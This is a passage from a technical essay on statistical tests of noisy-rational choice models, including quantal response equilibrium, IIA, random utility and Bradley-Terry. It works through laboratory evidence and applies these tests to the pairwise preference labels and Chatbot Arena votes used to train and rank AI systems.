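| Utility equals money, logit errors | 245.7 | 70% |
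| Free utility, logit errors | 181.5 | about 50% |
| Utility equals money, free errors | 94.7 | about 50% |
| Free utility, free errors | 93.8 | 30% |

For the whole group, the test rejected every version of the model at the 5% level, including the most flexible, because each statistic exceeded the threshold of about 12.6. But with 10,000 choices in each role, the test can detect very small departures from the model. The versions with free errors achieved more than 90% of the largest possible improvement in fit over random choice, and they best predicted the choices of students left out of the estimation.

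In the group data, relaxing the assumptions about the errors improved the fit much more than relaxing those about the utility function. The estimated utility was close to proportional to money, with significant risk aversion only for payoffs above about 40 euros. The estimated errors did not have the logit shape and favoured the top action. This bias was equivalent to about 3 euros, which matters because the two actions often differ in value by only a few euros. A researcher who assumed errors with a mean of zero would have to attribute the effects of the bias to something else, such as the shape of utility.

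The fall from 70% to 30% is good evidence that many of the rejections under the usual assumptions came from those assumptions, rather than from a failure of noisy maximisation. When Hoelzemann and colleagues simulated 2,000 rounds of data from a true QRE, a test at the 5% level that wrongly assumed utility equal to money still rejected the model at least 94% of the time. Some of the fall would have occurred anyway, since a model with more free parameters can fit more kinds of behaviour. The economics index RePEc lists a version of the study as published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2026.

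### Errors in beliefs

Invariance becomes less plausible if people are uncertain about what their opponents will do. In the Vienna game, if utility equals money, Top's advantage is mq − 8. A player who misjudges q by 0.1 misjudges this advantage by 1.6 euros when m is 16 and by 4.8 euros when m is 48. Even if her errors about q stay the same, her errors about the advantage grow with m. This violates invariance for changes in her own payoffs, but not necessarily for changes in her opponent's.

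In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) varied payoffs systematically and recorded participants' stated beliefs as well as their choices. They found that noise in both beliefs and actions was important, but people systematically violated the axioms of regular QRE and those of a rival model in which only beliefs are noisy. In a 2024 version of the paper, they report that most participants stated different beliefs when asked about the same game several times without feedback. They argue that neither learning nor measurement error explains this, and they estimate that noisy beliefs matter as much as noisy actions. If they are right, a researcher who rejects QRE with invariance may have found noise in beliefs rather than a failure to maximise.

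*Quantal response equilibrium with a continuum of types* (Friedman and Gonçalves, 2025) extends the tests to games in which players have private information. It identifies exactly which behaviour QRE allows in a class of games with two actions and infinitely many possible types of player. It then uses this result to build tests that assume no particular error distribution, and applies them to data from an experiment published in 2009.

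### What a failure to reject shows

A test may fail to reject the model because the data fit it or because there is too little data to reveal a violation. The Irvine experiment collected too little data on each student. Each played only 40 rounds, divided among two or four games and between two roles. In two of the three sessions, students played just two games, which gives a single inequality for each role. On average, a student's choice frequencies violated 42% of the inequalities, but most of these violations were too small relative to the sampling error to be significant.

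In simulations by Melo and colleagues, the test detected violations well, but those simulations used at least 1,000 rounds. The test is also conservative. With 1,000 rounds of artificial data that satisfied QRE, it rejected the model at the 5% level in only 9 of 500 trials, when an exact test would have rejected it in about 25. The 67 students for whom it didn't reject QRE are therefore weak evidence for the model. The 29 rejections are stronger evidence against the combined assumptions, since chance alone would produce about five.

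The individual results from Vienna are more informative because each student made 200 choices. Hoelzemann and colleagues simulated players who respond noisily to a mistaken belief about their opponent, using a model in which people underestimate how deeply others reason. With 200 choices, the test detected at least about 94% of these players. It also wrongly rejected 8 to 13% of simulated players who responded to correct beliefs. The 30% rejection rate among the students is too high to come from false alarms alone, so some students probably did violate the model. The other 70% may still include students whose violations were milder than the simulated ones.

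Even with unlimited data, passing such a test would show only that some fixed distribution of errors could explain the choices in the games studied. It would not show that the errors have the logit shape or would stay the same in a different kind of game.

### Invariance and people who judge AI outputs

When people compare two AI responses, invariance means that their errors have the same distribution whatever the quality of the responses. The usual Bradley-Terry model with a constant β assumes this and also fixes the shape of that distribution. But people probably make larger errors when comparing two long legal analyses than when comparing two short factual answers, which would violate invariance. If 60% prefer the better response in both cases, the model assigns both pairs the same difference in reward, although the difference between the legal analyses may be much larger.

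A direct test is harder than in the laboratory because nobody sets the reward of a response. But the rank-cumulative test needs only the order of the changes in reward, which a researcher could try to control. Suppose people choose the best of three answers to a question. The researcher then corrects two factual errors in the first answer and one similar error in the second, and leaves the third alone. If people value accuracy, then under the model neither the first answer's share of choices nor the combined share of the first two can fall.

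If the combined share fell, invariance may have failed, for instance because the corrections made the answers longer and harder to judge. Or the researcher may have been wrong about the reward, since some people may prefer a confident falsehood to a more qualified true statement. First asking people to choose between the corrected and uncorrected versions of each answer would help separate these explanations, although those choices would also contain errors.

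## Tests that add or remove options

A researcher can also leave the rewards alone and change which options people can choose from. The noisy-rational model assumes that if a café stops selling one of its three coffees, the other two keep their rewards and errors. If the researcher knows neither the rewards nor the shape of the noise, the model could fit any choices from a single set, but this assumption makes it testable against choices from different sets.

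### IIA, random utility and regularity

Economists and psychologists work with three conditions on how choice shares change from one set of options to another. From strictest to loosest, they are:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the ratio of two options' shares doesn't depend on what else is available. This is the condition from which Luce derived the Boltzmann model.
- Random utility: each choice maximises a utility drawn from one fixed distribution, whatever options are on offer.
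- Regularity across choice sets: adding an option never raises the share of an existing one.

Each condition implies the next. To see how much they differ, suppose people choose A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a researcher then offers the options in pairs:

| Share in a pair | Under IIA | Under random utility |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 62.5% | 50% to 70% |
| A against C | 71.4% | 50% to 80% |
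| B against C | 60% | 30% to 80% |

When C is removed, any draw of utilities that made A the best of the three still makes it better than B, so A keeps its 50%. B keeps its 30% for the same reason. Random utility allows C's 20% to go to A, B or both in any proportion, while IIA requires it to split five to three between A and B.

Random utility is therefore much less restrictive than the Boltzmann model, but it still allows only 3% of the possible combinations of pair shares. The three ranges are 20, 30 and 50 percentage points wide, and 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03.

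### Working out the rankings behind the choices

Only the order of the utilities affects a choice, so a random utility model amounts to a probability distribution over rankings. On each occasion the person draws a ranking and takes the highest-ranked option available. In 1960 H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak found formulas, now called Block-Marschak polynomials, that recover information about these rankings from choice shares.

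In the example, suppose A's share is 60% against B and 65% against C, and B's share against C is 55%. Removing B raises A's share from 50% to 65%. The extra 15% must come from occasions when B ranks first and A second. Repeating this for each option gives the whole distribution:

| Ranking, best first | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B gains when A goes: 55 − 30 | 25% |
| A, C, B | C gains when A goes: 45 − 20 | 25% |
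| B, A, C | A gains when B goes: 65 − 50 | 15% |
| B, C, A | C gains when B goes: 35 − 20 | 15% |
| C, A, B | A gains when C goes: 60 − 50 | 10% |
| C, B, A | B gains when C goes: 40 − 30 | 10% |

If an option's share had fallen when another option was removed, one of these probabilities would be negative and no random utility model could fit. With three options, no other pattern of choices can contradict random utility, so it is no more restrictive than regularity.

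With four options, the model rules out more than violations of regularity. Suppose A's share is 50% against B alone, 45% when C is added, 45% when D is added instead, and 25% when all four are available. A's share never rises when an option is added, and the other options' shares can satisfy regularity too. But under the model, the drop from 50% to 45% means that A ranks above B but below C in 5% of all choices, and the same is true with D in place of C. Adding both can therefore lower A's share by at most 10 points, so A should get at least 40% when all four are available, not 25%.

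The corresponding polynomial is 0.50 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.25 = −0.15. It is supposed to be the probability that A ranks above B but below both C and D, which can't be negative. In general, the polynomial for an option j and a group of other options B is

K(j, B) = Σ (−1)^(|B| − |C|) × P(j chosen when the options in C are missing)

where the sum runs over every subset C of B, including the empty set and B itself, and |B| is the number of options in B. The result is the probability that the options ranked above j are exactly those in B.

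Block and Marschak showed that random utility requires every polynomial to be zero or positive. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if no polynomial is negative, some distribution over rankings reproduces all the choice shares. Such a distribution can be built by drawing the top option using the shares from the full set, then drawing each later option in proportion to its polynomial, given the options already placed above it. Random utility therefore has no other testable implications for data of this kind.

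Testing all these inequalities on real data can take a lot of computation. Five options give 80 polynomials and ten give 5,120, while ten options have 3.6 million possible rankings. Turansick says in *An alternative approach for nonparametric analysis of random utility models* that the test Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye proposed in 2018 is infeasible in many applications because it describes the permitted shares by the corners of a many-sided shape. Turansick's equivalent test describes the same shape by its faces.

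### Removing a player's actions in a game

In a game, removing one of a player's actions can change how her opponents play, which changes the payoffs of her remaining actions. Haile and colleagues point out that this doesn't happen if the opponents' payoffs don't depend on what anyone else does, since they then have no reason to react. It also doesn't happen if the player moves first and her opponent sees the move before responding, because removing one action doesn't alter the response to the others. In both cases the remaining actions keep their expected payoffs, so Falmagne's theorem applies directly.

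For a player with three actions, Haile and colleagues count nine inequalities from four versions of the game, one with all three actions and one with each pair of actions. Six are regularity conditions, which imply the other three.

This test needs a weaker assumption than invariance. Removing an action is equivalent to lowering its payoff to minus infinity, so errors that never change with the payoffs also stay the same when an action is removed. But the person in the earlier example who judges large amounts less precisely violates invariance and can still pass this test, because it never changes the payoffs of the remaining actions. Haile and colleagues consider the approach particularly promising because the assumption is weak and there are many inequalities, although it works only in certain games.

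### Duplicates and near-duplicates

The oldest objection to IIA is a thought experiment from the economist Gerard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. Someone buying a record chooses a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time. The shop then adds a second recording of the same symphony, which she likes just as much as the first. Under IIA, the odds of her choosing Debussy over either Beethoven recording stay at three to two, so Debussy's share falls to 43% and she becomes more likely to buy Beethoven, even though she likes it less.

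A random utility model can avoid this result if her errors on the two Beethoven recordings are highly correlated, as in the earlier example of two film screenings. Debussy's share then stays near 60%.

Robots often use the Boltzmann model to predict how people will move, so *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested the model by adding options. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short paths around it, and 47.5% chose the left path. A second group saw the same paths plus two more on the right, just as short. The Boltzmann model predicts that the extra paths will reduce the left path's share to 23%. Of the 37 people in the second group, 41% chose the left path, and a statistical test rejected the model's prediction.

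That result refutes IIA for the group, but everyone in it may still satisfy IIA. Suppose half the people choose left over right 99% of the time, the other half do the opposite, and everyone follows the Boltzmann model. With two more paths on the right, the first half still go left 97% of the time and the second half almost never do. The group's share for the left path falls only from 50% to 49%. Si (2026) warns in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that pooled choices can violate standard models in this way because people differ.

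Random utility and regularity don't have this weakness. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, explain that both conditions consist of linear inequalities, so if every person satisfies them, the average does too. If a group's underlying choice probabilities violate regularity, at least one member must violate it.

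Bobu and colleagues' own model, LESS, divides each path's usual weight by the amount of similarity between that path and all the available ones:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here ξ is a path, R is its reward, s measures how similar two paths are, and the sum runs over every path ξ′, including ξ itself. Bobu and colleagues treated the three paths on the right as equivalent, so each got a third of its usual weight, and the predicted share for the left path stayed at 47.5%. The data didn't reject this prediction, but 37 people are too few to confirm it, since a prediction of 30% would have passed the same test. The model's testability also depends on choosing the similarity measure before seeing the choices.

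Near-duplicate options affect how much a robot learns from each demonstration when it infers rewards. The Boltzmann model divides probability among similar paths, so a path that resembles many others has a low probability even if its reward is high. A robot using that model learns too little from such a path and too much from an unusual one. In Bobu and colleagues' simulations, inference was more accurate when the robot assumed whichever model had generated the demonstrations, so LESS improves on the Boltzmann model only to the extent that it describes people better.

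They also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm through three household tasks, such as carrying a mug while keeping it away from a laptop. Nobody knew the true rewards, so the researchers checked whether the inferred reward stayed the same when they compared the demonstration with different random samples of alternative paths. With one demonstration of the laptop task and samples of 100 paths or fewer, LESS inferred rewards more consistently than the Boltzmann model. When they combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent.

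Rankings of several AI outputs can cause similar trouble. Suppose a language model produces one refusal and three nearly identical answers to a request. Half the annotators prefer the refusal to all three answers, and half prefer any of the answers to the refusal. With large samples, a researcher who fits the Boltzmann model gets different results from different kinds of data:

| Data from the same annotators | Implied share who prefer the refusal to a given answer |
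|---|---|
| Choices between pairs | 50% |
| Choices of the best of all four | 75% |
| Full rankings | 40% |

Only the first figure is right. When annotators pick the best of four, the refusal gets 50% and each answer gets about 17%, which under the model implies odds of three to one for the refusal over any one answer. A common way to fit full rankings treats each as a series of Boltzmann choices: the best output, then the best of those left, and so on. An annotator who puts the refusal last counts as having rejected it three times, which lowers its estimated reward. If the annotators followed the Boltzmann model at every step, all three figures would agree, so collecting more than one kind of data provides a test of IIA.

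### Decoys

Near-duplicates are a problem for IIA but not for random utility. The best-known evidence against random utility comes from decoys. A decoy is clearly worse than one option, the target, but not clearly worse than the target's competitor. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding a decoy can raise the target's share, which violates regularity.

In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, 36% of people chose an elegant pen over $6 in cash. When another group could also choose a less attractive pen, 46% took the elegant one. Anyone who ranks the elegant pen first among three options also ranks it above the cash, so no mixture of rankings can explain an increase. With about a hundred people in each group, the 10-point gap could be due to chance. The case against regularity therefore depends on how often researchers find the same pattern.

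Researchers have often found the decoy effect, but not everywhere. *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly* (McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2020) discusses a 2006 survey by Jörg Rieskamp and colleagues, which called the effect "highly robust" but documented no other evidence against regularity. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that the effect appeared when numbers described the products but rarely when people saw pictures or sampled the products. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts produced a reliable effect. Decoys show that regularity doesn't always hold, but it may still hold in most situations where nobody has designed the options to violate it.

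Other context effects need not violate regularity. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular relative to its rivals when a new option makes it the middle one. Suppose buyers split evenly between two cameras, and adding a more expensive third model changes the shares to 35% for the cheapest, 45% for the middle one and 20% for the new one. Among buyers of the original two, the middle camera's share has risen from 50% to 56%, which violates IIA. Both original cameras lost share, so regularity holds. With only three options, that is enough to make the shares compatible with random utility.

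### Direct tests of random utility

A decoy experiment tests one implication of random utility, whereas a 2020 study by McCausland and colleagues tested all of them together. Each of the 141 participants chose six times from every set of two or more that five options can form. There are 26 such sets, so each participant made 156 choices.

The options were lotteries like those Tversky used in 1969 to produce circular preferences. He expected people to compare prizes when two lotteries had similar chances of winning, and to compare expected payoffs when the chances were very different. Random utility allows mild but not extreme cycles in choices between pairs, so these lotteries gave people a good opportunity to violate it.

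For each person, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which here measures how much the data raised or lowered the probability that all the inequalities hold. They found strong evidence against random utility for four people. The data favoured it for most of the others, though the evidence for any one person was moderate at best, as expected with only six choices per set. Together, the results were strong evidence that a large majority satisfied random utility. Because Tversky's lotteries offered larger prizes only with smaller chances of winning, none was a decoy for another, so the result doesn't contradict the decoy experiments.

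People who face the same few lotteries 156 times may also learn or lose interest, which would change their choice probabilities during the experiment. In their 2024 design, McCausland and colleagues avoided this by showing each participant only one set from each of 32 groups of options, which included fine art, travel itineraries and pizza toppings. Forty people chose from each set. The design can't show whether a particular person satisfies random utility, but a violation in the population would still mean that at least one person doesn't.

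Economists also ran a large online test, with 12,297 choices from 2,135 people. They rejected random utility, but not the hypothesis that people consider only some of the available options. This is compatible with the lottery study, because a minority of people can cause pooled choices to violate random utility, and a larger sample can detect smaller violations. The design may also have encouraged people to overlook options, since it included a default that was worse than the alternatives but took no effort to choose.

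### Alternatives and what they still forbid

Evidence against IIA or random utility has led researchers to other models of choice from sets. These can fit behaviour that the Boltzmann model can't, but some still rule out a lot of possible behaviour.

*Elimination by aspects*, which Tversky proposed in 1972, can handle duplicate options. A person picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left or the remaining ones are indistinguishable. If the feature "by Debussy" has a weight of 3 and "by Beethoven" has a weight of 2, she buys Debussy 60% of the time, however many Beethoven recordings the shop adds.

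This model is a special case of random utility, so it rules out decoy effects. It also implies a transitivity condition on pairs and the multiplicative inequality, under which an option's share among three must be at least the product of its shares against each of the other two. Suppose A wins 80% of the time against B and 80% against C. Random utility requires A's share of all three to be at least 60%, but elimination by aspects requires at least 64%. McCausland and colleagues note that the same inequality holds for any random utility model with independent errors. Unlike regularity, the inequality can fail in a group even if every member satisfies it.

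*Limited-attention models*, in which a person notices only some of the options and picks the best of those, can explain decoy effects. Without restrictions on attention, such a model can fit any choice data, because the person could notice exactly one option each time, with whatever probabilities match the data. The planner that ignores the reward can fit any data in the same way.

Matias Cattaneo and colleagues use the mild restriction that adding an option can't raise the chance that a person notices a given group of the old options and nothing else. Suppose adding a cheap pen makes someone choose an elegant one more often. Under the restriction, the increase can't come from occasions when she overlooks the cheap pen, so she must sometimes notice it and still take the elegant one, which means she prefers the elegant pen. Under the model, preferences inferred this way can't form a cycle.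 If adding the elegant pen to some other set made her choose the cheap pen more often, no ranking could explain both results.

A stricter version assumes that she notices each option independently, with a fixed probability. If she ranks A above B above C, and notices them 50%, 60% and 100% of the time, she chooses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Removing B leaves A at 50% and gives all of B's 30% to C, whereas under IIA A would rise to 71%. Removing an option never changes the shares of options she ranks above it or lowers the shares of those she ranks below it, so decoy effects are again impossible.

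*Additive perturbed utility* is a special case of the perturbed utility models mentioned earlier. The person's probabilities p(j) maximise

Σ [u(j)p(j) − c(p(j))]

where u(j) is the utility of option j and the cost c is the same function for every option. The Boltzmann model is the special case in which c(p) is p ln p / β. At the best probabilities, the slope of the cost satisfies c′(p(j)) = u(j) − m, as long as every probability is positive. The number m is the same for all the options in a set and adjusts so that their probabilities add up to 1.

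Adding an option that she sometimes chooses raises m, so every existing option must lose some of its share. This rules out decoy effects. If one option is more popular in one set than in another, every other option that the two sets share must also be more popular in the first set. Two options must keep the same order of popularity in every set that contains both, because that order depends only on u.

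Near-duplicates are also a problem for additive perturbed utility. In the path experiment, the left path's share fell from 47.5% to 41%, and the original right path's share fell from 52.5% to about 20%, if we divide the second group's right-hand choices equally among the three paths. Under additive perturbed utility, both falls must reduce c′ by the same amount. But c′ always rises with p, and the fall from 52.5% to 20% includes the whole range from 47.5% to 41%, so it must reduce c′ by more. At face value, the group's choices are inconsistent with both additive perturbed utility and IIA, although differences between people could explain both failures.

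### How much data a test of IIA needs

IIA makes exact predictions but is hard to test. In his original book, Luce roughly estimated that comparing the ratio of two options' shares with and without a third option would take thousands of choices. Economists later devised formal tests that compare the rewards estimated with and without some option. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) describes simulations in which these tests performed badly. They often rejected IIA when the data came from a model that satisfies it, even in very large samples, and often failed to reject it when the data came from models that violate it.

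Seshadri and Ugander proved that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose a researcher wants a test that can detect any violation above a certain size δ, where δ is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the true choices and the closest Boltzmann model. If the test covers every possible set of n options, the number of choices it needs grows at least as fast as

√(n2ⁿ) / (δ² × (log n)^(5/2))

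For large n, this lower bound roughly doubles with every two options added. If the test covers only pairs, the bound is proportional to n/δ². The constant factor is unknown, so the result describes how the required sample size grows but doesn't give a number for a particular study.

The proof relies on violations that are hard to detect. Suppose people choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A, and in each pair they take the first option 55% of the time. Every option is equally popular overall, so the best-fitting Boltzmann model gives them all the same reward, and the violation shows only in the pattern around the loop. The pattern could also run in the other direction. A large collection of sets contains many separate loops, and the number of possible violations doubles with each one. A test that has to detect all of them can't concentrate its data on any one.

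Researchers rarely need such a test. Seshadri and Ugander suggest testing only the sets that matter in practice, since a researcher who only asks people to compare two or three options need not worry about violations in sets of 17. A researcher who expects one particular violation can test for it with far less data. Bobu and colleagues needed only 77 people, 40 in the first group and 37 in the second, because they knew that the Boltzmann model was likely to fail when paths were nearly identical.

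## Tests on the pairwise comparisons used to train AI systems

People who label text for AI training usually compare only two responses at a time, so their choices don't show what happens when options are added or removed. The rewards they assign to the responses are also unknown. A test of the noisy-rational model therefore has to rely on the relationship between choices on different pairs, which the Bradley-Terry model predicts exactly.

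### Log odds around a loop

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of choosing A over B equal β(r(A) − r(B)). If we add the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, each reward is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero. This total is called the cycle sum, and it is zero around any closed loop of pairs.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the converse for any set of items that the comparisons connect. If every cycle sum is zero, some set of rewards reproduces all the choice probabilities exactly. One such set gives a chosen item a reward of 0 and gives every other item the sum of the log odds along a path from it to the chosen item. Every path gives the same sum because the cycle sums are zero.

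With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs but only n − 1 independent differences in reward, which leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 restrictions. That is 1 for three items, 10 for six and 171 for twenty. If people compare only some of the pairs, the number of restrictions is the number of pairs compared minus (n − 1). If those pairs contain no loop, there are no restrictions, and Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their test statistic is then exactly zero, whatever people prefer.

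Suppose annotators choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 in each case, so under the noisy-rational model the odds of A over C must be 49 to 9, or 84%. If the annotators choose A over C only 70% of the time, the log odds around the loop are 0.85, 0.85 and −0.85, and the cycle sum is 0.85 instead of the required 0.

Chance could produce a sum like this, so the researcher needs its standard error. A log odds estimated from m labels has a variance of about 1/(mp(1 − p)), or 1/21 for 100 labels at 70%. The sum of three independent estimates therefore has a standard error of √(3/21), or 0.38. The z-score is 0.85/0.38, or about 2.2, and chance alone would produce a z-score that far from zero about once in 40 tries. Detecting smaller violations takes much more data. If the true share for A over C were 75%, the researcher would need about 330 labels on each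 pair for an 80% chance of rejecting the model at the 5% level.

A cycle sum can be nonzero even when preferences don't run in a circle. In the example, most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, but the model fails because the preference for A over C is too weak to fit the other two.

### Weaker kinds of transitivity

Psychologists have defined several looser conditions on choices between pairs. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time:

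| Condition | Share for A over C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity: at least one half | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity: at least the smaller of the other two shares | at least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity: at least the larger of the other two shares | at least 80% |
| Some fixed, increasing function of the reward difference | above 80% |
| Bradley-Terry | 85.7% |

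As *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) points out, each of these conditions implies the ones above it.

The fourth condition assumes a single reward but lets any increasing function turn reward differences into choice probabilities. With three items it is only slightly stricter than strong stochastic transitivity, but with four it can be much stricter. If A's reward lead over B is larger than C's lead over D, then A's lead over C must also be larger than B's lead over D, because both mean that r(A) + r(D) > r(B) + r(C). So if people choose A over B 65% of the time and C over D 60% of the time, they must choose A over C more often than B over D. If they instead chose A over C 66% of the time and B over D 80% of the time, that would rule out every such function, even though these four shares can satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

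If a researcher assumes a particular function, the prediction is exact again. With normal errors, the share for A over C in the table would be 86.3%. A researcher would need more than ten thousand labels on A and C alone to distinguish that from 85.7%, so tests of this kind provide very little evidence about whether the errors are logistic or normal.

Random utility, the idea that people draw a ranking each time they choose, doesn't fit into this order. For pairs it implies the triangle inequality, which says that the share choosing A over B plus the share choosing B over C can exceed the share choosing A over C by at most 100 percentage points. In the example, the share choosing A over C could be as low as 40%. Someone who is equally likely to have the ranking ABC, BCA or CAB chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity,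 although her preferences are transitive at every moment.

### Evidence from people's choices

In 1969 Tversky repeatedly offered pairs of lotteries to eight students, whom he selected because they seemed prone to circular choices. He concluded that several violated weak stochastic transitivity. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a corrected test and found a significant violation in only one of the eight.

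In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of supposedly intransitive people and animals. They argued that many of the results fitted a mixture of transitive rankings. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a 2015 commentary on a brain study, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter raised a similar objection to the index used in that study to identify intransitive people. Because the index did not come from any model of choice, they reclassified the participants using weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model.

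Later work has found similar results. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes an experiment in which people chose 15 times between each pair from a set of five items. Even people with damage to a brain region important for decisions had transitive, though unstable, preferences. A review, *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, calls violations of transitivity "relatively scarce".

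Most of these studies used transitivity as the null hypothesis, so they may have found few violations partly because they had little data. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, makes intransitivity the null hypothesis, so a rejection is evidence for transitivity. The statistic measures how much worse the best intransitive explanation fits the data than the observed shares do, and the test rejects intransitivity at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds about 4.23. With 100 labels per pair and shares of 70% for A over B, B over C and A over C, the statistic is 16.5, so the same labels that count against Bradley-Terry are strong evidence for weak stochastic transitivity. If the share for A over C were 60%, the statistic would be 4.0, just below the threshold.

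Strong stochastic transitivity is much easier to doubt. Suppose response A2 is A1 with one typing error corrected, and C takes a completely different approach to the prompt. Annotators might choose A2 over A1 95% of the time, but split evenly between A1 and C. Correcting one typing error will hardly change how the response compares with C, so they might choose A2 over C 51% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity and Bradley-Terry both require that last figure to be at least 95%. A random utility model can explain these choices by giving A1 and A2 highly correlated errors, as with the two recordings of the same symphony.

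*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests strong stochastic transitivity on the preferences that language models express. The test rejected the condition for every combination of model and dataset, even with controls for option order. This is a reason to be cautious about AI-generated labels, but it is not evidence about people.

### What the fit recovers when the model is false

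A developer can fit Bradley-Terry rewards even to choices that violate the model. Xing models annotators with limited attention. The log odds on a pair equal a default tendency plus the product of the reward difference and the attention the pair receives. The reward here is what annotators would judge after careful thought. If there are no default tendencies and every pair receives the same attention, attention only rescales the rewards. If attention differs between pairs, the log odds around a cycle generally do not sum to zero.

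When all the choice probabilities are close to 50%, Xing proves, the fitted rewards approximately minimise

Σ w(i, j)[ℓ(i, j) − (r(i) − r(j))]²

where ℓ(i, j) is the true log odds of i over j, w(i, j) is that pair's share of the labels, and the sum runs over the pairs that people compared. Geometrically, this is a projection: the fit finds the closest set of log odds that some reward could produce and discards the rest, which circulates around the loops. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a version for any probabilities. The fit then minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, again weighted by how often each pair appears.

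The discarded part can change the ranking. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other two. Their log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C. Fitting the model to equal numbers of labels on each pair gives these results:

| Pair | True share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
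| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right about every pair, but the fitted reward is higher for B than for A, so a system trained to maximise it would produce B.

Counting wins explains the reversal. When every pair has the same number of labels, the maximum-likelihood fit ranks the items by total wins. With 100 labels on each pair, A wins about 120 of its 200 comparisons and B wins about 128, mostly because B beats C so often, so the fit ranks B above A. If annotators compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the fit would rank A first. The developer's choice of which pairs to show can therefore determine which response the fitted reward favours, even if nobody's preferences change.

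Even the link to total wins can fail when the model is fitted in a different way. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) uses a spectral method, which computes the rewards from a matrix of choice probabilities. The paper proves that, for n items, a departure from the model of order 1/√n is enough to make the spectral ranking disagree with a ranking by average wins.

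### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote on which is better. Xing tested the cycle sums on 57,477 of these votes, treating each language model as an item with a single reward. Xing removed ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group, which had 32 language models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Because 32 rewards have only 31 independent differences, the noisy-rational model imposed 74 − 31 = 43 restrictions.

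Even if Bradley-Terry were exactly true, random variation in the votes would make the estimated cycle sums differ from zero. Xing therefore fitted the model, used it to generate 2,000 artificial sets of votes, and measured how much of the variation in the log odds was cyclic. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the artificial sets and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of them. In the real votes it was 4.2%, which gives a p-value of 0.008. A likelihood-ratio test gave nearly the same result, with a statistic of 70.6 compared with about 43 expected under the model.

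The result depends somewhat on how Xing handled the votes. It remained significant when the minimum number of votes per pair was 50 or 200, but counting each tie as half a win for both sides raised the p-value to 0.06. Adding pairs with few votes as well made the result insignificant. The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts and absent for mathematical ones, but there were too few votes to test each type of prompt reliably.

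The test also assumes that votes are independent, which may not be true if some people vote many times or submit similar prompts. With an average of about 200 votes per pair, a correlation of only 0.003 between votes on the same pair would make the variance of the vote totals about 1.6 times as large as the test assumes. That would be enough to explain a statistic of 70.6 instead of 43. *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (Luo and Liu, 2026) shows a similar problem in simulations of a different test, which checks whether all items have equal rewards. With nine comparisons per pair and a correlation of 0.10, that test rejected a true hypothesis 59% of the time at a nominal level of 5%.

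Even if the violation is real, it may not be due to attention, as Xing acknowledges. The votes combine many prompts and many voters, and pooling can cause violations of Bradley-Terry just as it can of IIA. Suppose half the prompts are about coding and half are about writing. For coding, models B and C have equal rewards and model A's is 2 higher. For writing, A and B have equal rewards and C's is 2 lower. With β at 1, people choose A over B 69% of the time, B over C 69% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Bradley-Terry holds exactly for every prompt, but when applied to the pooled votes, it requires 83% for the last pair. A reward model that scores individual responses could fit these choices perfectly.

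The violation is small. After correcting for sampling noise, Xing estimates that the best single set of rewards loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. A forecaster who predicted 50% when the true probability was 52% would lose about as much.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, also tested Chatbot Arena votes. They fitted rewards to half the votes and used the other half to estimate how far the true probabilities were from the fitted ones. They compared this distance with a threshold that data simulated from the choice model would exceed only 5% of the time, and repeated the test with many random splits. The distance exceeded the threshold in about 10% of splits for small groups of language models and in about 60% for the 21 language models with the most votes.

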